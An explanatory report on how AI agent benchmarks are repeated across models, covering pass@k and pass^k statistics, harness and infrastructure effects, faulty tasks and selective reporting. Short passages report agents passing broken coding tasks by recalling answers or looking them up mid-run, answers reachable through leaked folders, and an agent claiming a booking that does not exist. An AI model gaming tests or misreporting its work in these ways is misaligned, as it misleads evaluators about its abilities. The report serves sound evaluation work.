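# Repeated benchmarking of many models to track trends in agentic capability

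## What a repeated agent benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use repeatedly to measure what an AI system can do. Most older benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consist of self-contained questions, and a program compares the model's answers with a key. An agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an airline's booking system, and reading what they return. An agent benchmark consists of jobs for the agent to do, such as repairing software or changing a customer's flight.

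Repeated benchmarking means running the same tasks on many models, as far as possible under the same conditions. A single result describes one model on one occasion, but a series that adds each new model can show how fast models are improving at agentic tasks.

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in software called a harness, or scaffold, which supplies the instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model chooses, passes the results back and keeps a record of what has happened so far. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together.

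### One run, from instruction to grade

SWE-bench is among the most widely used benchmarks for agents that write software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built its 2,294 tasks from real repairs to 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and kept those that resolved a reported problem, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. Each task gives the agent the text of the problem report and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the human repair or the tests that came with it.

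*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the complete record of one attempt by GPT-4 Turbo. The model is long out of date, but the record is short enough to follow. The task comes from Requests, a Python library for sending messages to web servers. A user had reported that when a program supplied the request type as raw bytes, the library converted it to text wrongly, so GET reached the server as `b'GET'` and the server replied "not found". The harness gave the model this report, a list of commands, and instructions to issue one command at a time and wait for the result.

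The model's first command searched for sessions.py, the file named in the report. The harness ran the search and returned two matches. The model opened the one outside the build folder and received the first 100 of its 671 lines. The faulty call wasn't in those lines, so the model searched the file for the function's name, and the harness returned line 428. The model jumped to that line and replaced it with a few lines that decode bytes into ordinary text first. Then it created a small script, filled it with a request of the kind the user had described, and ran it. The script printed status code 200, which means success. The model deleted the script and submitted its work with its tenth command.

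*SWE-Master* (2026) describes an agent's run as a loop in which every step has the same form. The model uses the history so far to produce reasoning and a tool call, and the environment executes the call and returns an observation. The model's output and the observation are added to the history, and the loop continues until the model submits or reaches a step limit. Yang and colleagues limited spending rather than steps, allowing $4 per task. When an agent exceeded that limit, the harness submitted whatever edits existed.

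A program grades each submission by applying the changes to the code and running the tests that failed before the original repair and passed after it, along with a median of 51 others that check whether older features still work. The task counts as solved only if all of them pass. The Requests repair passed, but the same agent solved only 286 of the 2,294 tasks. The human developer had fixed the bug by calling a conversion function that the library already contained, while the agent had written its own. The tests do not detect that difference, although Yang and colleagues remark that the agent's version may be harder to maintain.

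*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of this field, lists many successors to SWE-bench. Some extend it to other programming languages, some add problems with images, and some ask for new features instead of repairs. Benchmarks outside software need other graders. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, a second language model plays the customer. The grader compares the shop's or airline's database at the end of the conversation with the single correct final state, and checks that the agent's messages contained the information the customer had asked for. Anthropic's engineers explain that graders should look at the database because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

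A pass or fail result leaves out nearly everything else about a run, so some testers also keep the transcripts. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied what agents built on 9 models did in a private set of 71 hacking exercises. One reason it gives is that a bug in the test can stop an agent from succeeding, so the pass rate alone can understate the agent's ability.

### Models, tasks and runs

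A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task, scored 1 for success or 0 for failure. A repeated benchmark collects these scores in a table indexed by model, task and run. Several runs per task are necessary because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can repair a program on one attempt and fail on the next. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) contains such a table, with 6,300 scores from seven models that each attempted 300 software tasks three times, 60 tasks in each of five programming languages.

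In this smaller, invented example, each of three models attempts each of four tasks eight times. Each task cell shows the number of successes out of eight. The last three columns show averages over the tasks, which are used in the calculations over the next few pages.

| Model | Released | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
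| B | July | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| C | next January | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

One row shows how good a model is on these tasks and how consistent it is. Model A succeeds in 12 of its 32 runs, always solves the first task, and never solves the third. Measuring how fast models are improving takes several rows with dates attached, and here the average rises by 12.5 percentage points every six months. Anthropic's engineers describe this kind of improvement on SWE-bench Verified, a more carefully checked version of SWE-bench, where they write that models went from 40% to more than 80% in a single year.

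The columns show that every model always solves task 1, so it no longer separates them, and that no model ever solves task 4. Task 4 may be very hard, or it may be impossible to pass as written. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken. If task 4 is broken, the highest possible score in the example is 0.75, and Model C's 0.63 is much closer to the maximum than it appears. Yao and colleagues checked for such faults before publishing by running each of their retail tasks more than 40 times with one model and inspecting every task with a low success rate.

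Because all the models attempt the same tasks, an analyst can compare two rows of results task by task. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) does this for two agent designs. In each of 10,000 rounds, it draws tasks at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all runs of each drawn task for both designs, and recomputes the gap between the designs. The middle 95% of these gaps shows how much the result depends on which tasks were in the set.

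Strictly, each row gives the result for a model in a particular harness. Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% of SWE-bench when it had to write its repair in one attempt from files chosen by a search program, and 10.46% in the harness built by Yang and colleagues. The harness is one of several factors besides ability that can change a score.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

The main score is usually pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt, averaged over runs. With N tasks and R runs of each, it is the total number of successes divided by N × R. Runs that broke off early normally count as failures.

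Two agents can have the same pass@1 and behave quite differently. One might solve half the tasks every time and the other half never. Another might solve every task half the time. Two further measures tell them apart. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has made n runs at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are:

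pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. C(n, k) is therefore the number of different groups of k runs that can be drawn from the n runs. Of those groups, C(n−c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. The benchmark's overall figure is the average over all its tasks.

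On task 2, Model A succeeded in four of eight runs, so n = 8 and c = 4. For k = 2, the eight runs make 28 possible pairs. Six pairs contain two failures, six contain two successes, and sixteen contain one of each. So pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or 0.79, and pass^2 is 6/28, or 0.21.

Treating the measured success rate of 0.5 as the true one gives biased estimates: 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 for pass@2 and 0.5² = 0.25 for pass^2. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the pass@k estimator above, showed this bias for pass@k. The calculation in effect lets the same run fill both places in a pair. One failure can then count as two, which makes pass@k too low on average, and one success can count as two, which makes pass^k too high. The paper used 200 attempts per problem, enough to make the bias small for low k. Agent runs cost far more than short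 programs, and about three per task is common. The unbiased formula also needs at least k runs, so it can't be used to compute pass^8 from three.

Which measure matters depends on the use. A high pass@k is useful if something, such as unit tests, can pick out the good attempt. The model that Chen and colleagues studied solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. A customer who wants a refund gets one attempt, and Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for this kind of work. Their best agent, built on GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% eight times out of eight. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. It was higher because the agent's successes clustered on tasks it could do almost every time. This is also why the formula has to be applied to each task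 before averaging.

Newer models score higher but still often fail to repeat their successes. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of tool use in software products, Kimi K3 had the top score, 73.79% on a single attempt. It solved 87.62% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 58.82% all three times. GPT-5.5 solved 82.97% at least once and 57.59% all three times.

### Three kinds of series

The simplest series keeps the tasks fixed, adds new models as they come out, and plots results against release date. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released over 24 months, on two fixed benchmarks, several times per task. Accuracy climbed over the period while reliability improved only slightly. Showing this lag required more than one model and more than one run per task. One component of their reliability score is the average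 over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate on a task. It equals 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

A developer can also keep the tasks fixed and test a single model at several points in its training. The rows are then checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and the horizontal axis is the amount of training. The architecture, developer and harness stay the same, so any rise in the curve that isn't due to chance must come from the training between checkpoints. This series shows only how an ability grows within one model. Outsiders can rarely build such a series for a leading commercial system, because the company keeps the intermediate checkpoints private.

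Over longer periods the tasks themselves have to change, because models come to solve all the old ones or the answers leak into training data. Jimenez and colleagues designed their collection process so that it can keep supplying tasks from problem reports written after a model's training ended. Scores on new tasks can't be compared with earlier scores unless some models attempt both sets. Suppose last year's best model scored 90% on the old tasks and this year's best scores 30% on the new ones. The drop alone doesn't show whether the tasks got harder or the models got worse. If last year's model scores 10% on the new tasks, the new set is harder and this year's model is better. With enough models tested on both sets, an analyst can estimate the size of both differences and put all the results on one scale.

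Some researchers replace the percentage with a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if an agent is expected to succeed at it half the time. Others fine-tune every model on the same examples before testing, so that a difference in preparation isn't mistaken for a difference in ability.

### Where the demand came from

Some of the push for agent benchmarks came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which invited proposals for benchmarks of language-model agents in November 2023. At the time, some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few sectors. Existing tests could not settle the question, because most consisted of self-contained questions for chatbots, and the few that tested agents used games or small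 web tasks. Open Philanthropy wanted suites whose hardest tasks would take a human expert a few hours or more. It also wanted scores that would rise gradually as models improved, because a jump from below 10% to above 50% gives little warning. The call for proposals led to $25 million in grants.

A second call, which closed in April 2025, covered the science of measurement as well as new tasks. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* described capability evaluations as "closer to snapshots of current model performance than guides to future development". Under the heading "Scaling trends for everything", it asked how different capabilities grow with model size, computing power, and improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and harnesses. It also asked whether cheap tests could predict the results of expensive ones, and what kind of improvement should require evaluators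 to retest an old model. Grants could range from $200,000 to $5 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*.

*Evals projects I'd like to see*, a personal wish list by a member of the funder's staff, compared current practice to "model whispering" and asked for statistical methods made for agent benchmarks. In the discussion below it, a reader proposed another series that would take one old model, add the prompting, harness and training improvements discovered since its release, and track how far its best score rises. Because the underlying model would stay the same, the series would measure how much of the apparent progress comes from everything built around it.

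## Why a single benchmark report can mislead

When a company announces that its new model solves 64% of a benchmark, the figure depends on the model, but also on the harness, the spending limit, the settings, luck, faulty tests and the company's choice of which result to publish. Some of these factors move a score by a point or two, and others by more than thirty.

### Chance

Chance affects a score even if the tester does everything right. Take an agent with probability p of solving a task drawn at random from a large pool. Its result is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average is p. A success lies 1 − p away from that average and a failure lies p away from it. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore

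p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of tasks solved out of n has variance np(1 − p). Turning that number into a rate means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get on an endless supply of similar tasks:

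SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose an agent can solve half of all tasks of the kind a benchmark tests. The standard error of its score is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points, on 500 tasks, and 5 points on 100 tasks. About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so the agent will usually score between 46% and 54% on 500 tasks, and between 40% and 60% on 100.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The simple formula for this error assumes that tasks are independent, but real tasks often come in groups. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for the grouping. The simple formula may also understate the error on SWE-bench, which takes all its tasks from 12 Python projects.

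### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 500 tasks once, with these results:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 205 | 60 |
| A fails | 30 | 205 |

Model A scores 53% and model B scores 47%. A reader who has only those two percentages must combine their standard errors, about 2.2 points each, which gives a standard error of about 3.2 points for the gap. The 95% range for A's lead runs from just below zero to about 12 points, so B might be as good as A.

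A reader with the full table can estimate A's lead more precisely without running the agents again. Each task scores +1 if only A solves it (12% of tasks), −1 if only B does (6%), and 0 if the agents get the same result. The average is 0.06, and the average square is 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18. The variance is 0.18 − 0.06², or 0.1764, and the standard error is √(0.1764/500), or 1.9 points. The range for A's lead is now 2.3 to 9.7 points, which excludes zero.

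The paired calculation is more precise because tasks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. Miller writes this as

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two agents succeed and fail on the same tasks. The unpaired method leaves it out, as if each agent had sat a different exam.

Scores on the same benchmark can come from different sets of tasks or different versions of the harness. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks. An agent that scored 70% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500, depending on the missing 23. Epoch's own results come from 484 tasks, and it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.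 A model tested in March may therefore have an advantage over one tested in January.

### More tasks or more runs

The standard error of a score combines two kinds of luck. A different set of tasks might have suited the agent better, and the same agent might have done better on a second attempt at the same tasks. Let x be the agent's long-run success rate on one task. V_task is the variance of x from task to task, and V_run is the average of x(1 − x), the variance of a single attempt. With n tasks and K runs of each,

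SE² = V_task/n + V_run/(nK)

Extra runs shrink only the run term, while extra tasks shrink both. Miller works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that V_task is 1/12 and V_run is 1/6. Applied to a benchmark of agent tasks, those values give the following standard errors:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 |
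| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 |

Running 500 tasks four times takes twice as many attempts as running 1,000 tasks once, and the resulting score is no more precise. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error on 500 tasks would still be 1.3 points.

Testers still have reasons to repeat runs. Good tasks are expensive to write, and adding them to an established benchmark makes it a different benchmark. Repeats also matter more when two agents are similar, because comparing them on the same tasks cancels much of the task variance but not the run variance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that testers publish the intraclass correlation, V_task/(V_task + V_run), which is the share of the variance that comes from the tasks. In Miller's example it is one third.

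### Identical runs of the same agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured run-to-run variation directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models, each in two harnesses and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation across passes was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

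Their figures also allow an estimate of the split for real agents. Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, averaged 63.5% in a minimal harness called nano-agent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between passes. The formula for a single pass at 63.5% gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. Comparing the squares of these two numbers shows that variation between runs accounts for about a quarter of the variance and the choice of tasks for the rest. Averaging ten passes instead of using one would therefore lower the standard error only to about 1.9 points. For DeepSWE-preview, a weaker model in a different harness, variation between runs accounts for about half of the variance.

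An agent's results can vary between runs even at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory make a model choose the same words every time. Tiny rounding differences in the computation can still change a word, and everything the agent does next builds on the words it has already produced. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) about a task from Django, a web framework. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", which led to different first commands. One run put its repair in the wrong place and failed, and the other succeeded. Over ten passes at temperature zero, the same model's score in the second harness ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

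Miller advised against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can change the quantity being measured. DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about nine passes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement, and 36 for a 1-point improvement. Few testers can afford so many passes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent once through eight benchmarks at about $800. These pass counts concern performance on the same 500 tasks, so a claim about software repair in general also has to allow for the choice of tasks.

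### The computer the agent works on

An agent that writes and runs programs can score differently depending on how much memory and processing power it gets. Engineers at Anthropic noticed this when their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, did not match the public leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

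Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes the experiment that followed. The engineers kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. With no limit, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under strict enforcement, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%. The drop in errors explained only part of the gain. Tripling the allowance removed most of the errors without clearly changing the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With more than triple the allowance, the agent began to solve tasks using methods that the tighter limits had ruled out.

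One task involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of data-science packages, which works on a machine with plenty of memory but fails on one with little. Others write the code for the calculations themselves and need very little memory. The memory limit therefore affects the models' ranking as well as their scores.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 tasks, each run ten times. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of under 3 points unless they know that both agents had the same setup. The engineers also had the impression that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but they did not measure this.

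### Two harnesses, one model

Changing the harness can have a much larger effect. In nano-agent, Devstral-2 solved about twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview, 63.5% against 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the harness DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, the scores were 34.9% and 34.4%. Someone who saw only the R2E-Gym results would conclude that the two models were about equally capable.

The best-known recent case is the ARC-AGI-3 score of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results from the same day on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

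ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, obtained the 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. This harness gives the model all the information needed to solve each game, but carries forward only the notes the model writes. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and replaces the older part of a long conversation with a condensed version (compaction).

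The 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores, because those models played under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. The 99.9% is evidence that Astra can play almost all of these games efficiently when it has the memory features its developer provides. It isn't comparable to Sol's 7.8%, although many news reports compared the two. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

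OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July how much those features could raise Sol's score. The official harness dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long and discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only about a sixth as much text. The gain came from better elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can already do.

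ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a truly general AI should manage with it. OpenAI objects that the harness creates artificial test conditions by discarding its models' reasoning. It says the models are trained with their reasoning retained and customers use them that way. Both harnesses are useful if readers know which one produced a result, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels the harnesses.

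### Budget and retries

Developers can also raise a score by letting the agent think longer or try more often. Astra has a setting for reasoning effort, and ARC Prize tested six levels of it in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
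| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, so the value of a larger reasoning budget depended on the harness. Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting in both cases, which makes effort level a poor guide to what a test costs.

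Retries are an older way to raise a score. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) examined agents for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The version they used supplies example tests with each problem, so an agent can check its answer and try again. Several research groups had published elaborate agents that debugged their programs or reflected on their mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues compared these with simply asking the model again, up to five times, with a slightly higher temperature each time. The simple method was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost over 50 times as much.

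Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues concluded that a score reported without its cost can't show whether an agent is well designed, because anyone can raise accuracy by paying for more attempts. They were more cautious about dismissing elaborate reasoning in the journal version of their paper (2025). By then, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had beaten the older GPT-4o with retries, even when both used the same amount of computing.

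Some leaderboards have since included cost in their results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers nine benchmarks and tests some models at several levels of reasoning effort to see what the extra accuracy costs. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific research tasks, calculates every agent's cost from one frozen list of prices, so an agent can't appear to become more efficient just because a company cut its prices. The suite also labels each entry by how reproducible it is and how closely the testers controlled its conditions.

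### Faulty tasks

A faulty task can lower or raise a score. A correct repair fails if the tests check for something that isn't in the instructions, and an incomplete repair passes if the tests check too little.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such faults. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which found many faults that the first had missed. The auditors began with the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

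That percentage covers only the audited tasks, though it is easy to misread as the error rate of the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the auditors had chosen tasks where they expected to find problems. They did not examine the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can be passed, but they could be too lenient.

The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`. The instructions never mention that name, so an agent fails if it solves the problem but names the function something else.

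If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no agent could legitimately score above about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, close to that limit. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning mentioned an option that Django added in a later version and that the instructions did not call for. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recite details of some original repairs from memory. This is evidence of contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

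The recommendation lasted about five months. The top score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of that benchmark too. This time an automated filter read the instructions, tests and agents' attempts for every task and flagged 286 as suspicious. Of those, a researcher working with AI agents judged 200 broken, and a separate panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 public tasks, so they are not comparable with the 59.4% from the earlier audit. They may also be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

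The leading agent scored 80.3%, but solving every sound task would give a score of at most 73%, so it must have passed some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient. On others, the agent may guess the unstated requirement, remember the answer, or look it up during the run, as Cursor, a company that makes coding software, found agents doing on this benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new tasks written by experienced developers specifically for testing.

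Impossible tasks distort comparisons between agents less than they distort each agent's score, because every agent fails them. They do shrink the leader's measured advantage. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, a 7.5-point lead on the remaining tasks becomes a 6-point lead overall.

### Selective reporting

A developer who runs a test several times and publishes the best result will overstate the model's ability, even if every run was fair. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, so publishing the best of ten runs with the same setup would add about 2.3 points to the model's average score.

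The clearest evidence that companies have been able to choose which results to publish comes from chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release.

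To test how much a company could gain by choosing which result to publish, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each rating had an uncertainty of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary chance variation, but a company allowed to choose would have published 1069. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap may reflect a difference in quality as well as luck. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard, but their affiliation matters little for the experiment with identical copies because its design is so simple.

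Private versions also make progress harder to track. Singh and colleagues point out that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one customers can use, so the model's name may not identify what the testers measured.

### When the best score is the right one

Developers have a reasonable defence of publishing their best result, which is that a test with a poor harness or a small budget underestimates the most a model can do. Someone deciding whether a model is capable of a serious cyberattack should want to know how it performs with good tools and plenty of attempts, since an attacker would look for the same advantages. The July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol supports this argument, because changing two settings raised the same model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

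A developer can justify using better tools and larger budgets if it states them, but not reporting the luckiest of several identical runs, because the extra points would disappear in a repeat. A developer can avoid this by choosing the harness and settings on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that many agent benchmarks lacked an adequate set of held-out tasks for this.

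A best-effort score also understates what a model can do if nobody has found the best settings. Before July, readers might have taken the official result for Sol's limit on these games. The model can score at least 38.3% with those settings, and it might score higher with a better harness.

The argument is weakest for measuring how fast models are improving. Companies put different amounts of work into elicitation, and some of the methods available for this year's model did not exist when last year's came out. A rise from one best-effort score to the next can therefore come from the model, the harness or the budget. To find out how much came from the model, a tester has to run last year's model in this year's harness with the same budget.

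## How trends in tool use and multi-step work are measured

The conditions of an agent test are hard to keep fixed because they include software, other AI models and sometimes live websites, all of which change over time.

### What testers try to hold fixed

A benchmark's tasks can change between versions. The airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, originally had 50 tasks, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Rabanser and colleagues use only the other 26. Agents score clearly higher on this smaller set, so anyone who compared an old result on 50 tasks with a new one on 26 would see progress that had not happened.

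The tools have to work, and work the same way for every model. When the Princeton researchers audited their harness for GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file handling, they found that the agent failed every task with an Excel file because a software package was missing. They also found that the agent could get the answers from a folder it could open or from copies of the questions and answers online, and that the names of other folders revealed which benchmark it was taking. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes the repairs. The missing package lowered scores and the leaks could raise them, so results from before and after the repairs don't belong on the same trend line.

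The same limit on steps or spending can affect models differently. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 842 professional tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 15.5 steps per task on average, and Gemini 3.6 Flash took 47.0. A limit of 30 steps would probably stop many of Gemini's runs and few of Sonnet's. A spending limit allows more work whenever a company cuts its prices. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so the same budget bought five times as much text.

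Scores also depend on the grader. Li and colleagues use GPT-5.5 to check each run against a list of requirements. They regraded three models' runs on a sample of 50 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The share of tasks on which the model met every requirement for the finished work fell from 52% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.8, from 42% to 28% for GLM-5.2, and from 20% to 8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The order of the models stayed the same, but a series that switched graders halfway would show a large drop even if the models performed the same. The language model that plays the customer in τ-bench needs to stay the same for similar reasons.

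The model itself can change during a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some companies replace a model without notice while keeping its name. Services that resell access to many models may also supply copies compressed in different ways under the same name. Testers can't prevent either problem, but they can record the date of every run.

### One harness for every model, or the best for each

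Testers disagree about whether to use the same harness for every model. Testing this way shows what happens when a user changes only the model. Li and colleagues, for example, ran all eight models in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

Using the same harness for every model can still favour some models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard project tried two harnesses on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Browser-Use controls the browser through automation software, while SeeAct works from screenshots. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. If the newest model came from Anthropic, the trend would look flatter when measured with SeeAct than with Browser-Use.

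Using the same harness for every model can also distort the trend. An old harness may lack memory features that new models depend on, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which makes the trend look too flat. With a harness built for new models, the trend can look too steep because older models fail when they never learned the required format for tool calls.

Testing each model with its best harness measures what a skilled developer can get out of the model, but the resulting trend combines improvements in harnesses with improvements in models.

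Running both models in both harnesses gives a clearer picture. These scores are invented:

| | 2025 harness | 2026 harness |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 30% | 38% |
| 2026 model | 42% | 60% |

A series that tests each year's model in that year's harness would show a gain of 30 points. Replacing the old model with the new one adds 12 points in the old harness and 22 in the new one. Neither number is the model's true contribution, because the new harness adds 18 points to the new model's score but only 8 to the old model's. Comparisons of models in the same harness used to be rare. Of the nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, only two already had results for at least four of the paper's models in the same harness.

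### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The leaderboard's Princeton-led team wrote software that runs other people's harnesses. A harness needs to provide only one function, which accepts a task and returns the agent's response. The software starts hundreds of rented virtual machines, gives each a task, records every call to the model and adds up the cost. Because the tasks run in parallel, a benchmark that might otherwise take weeks finishes in hours.

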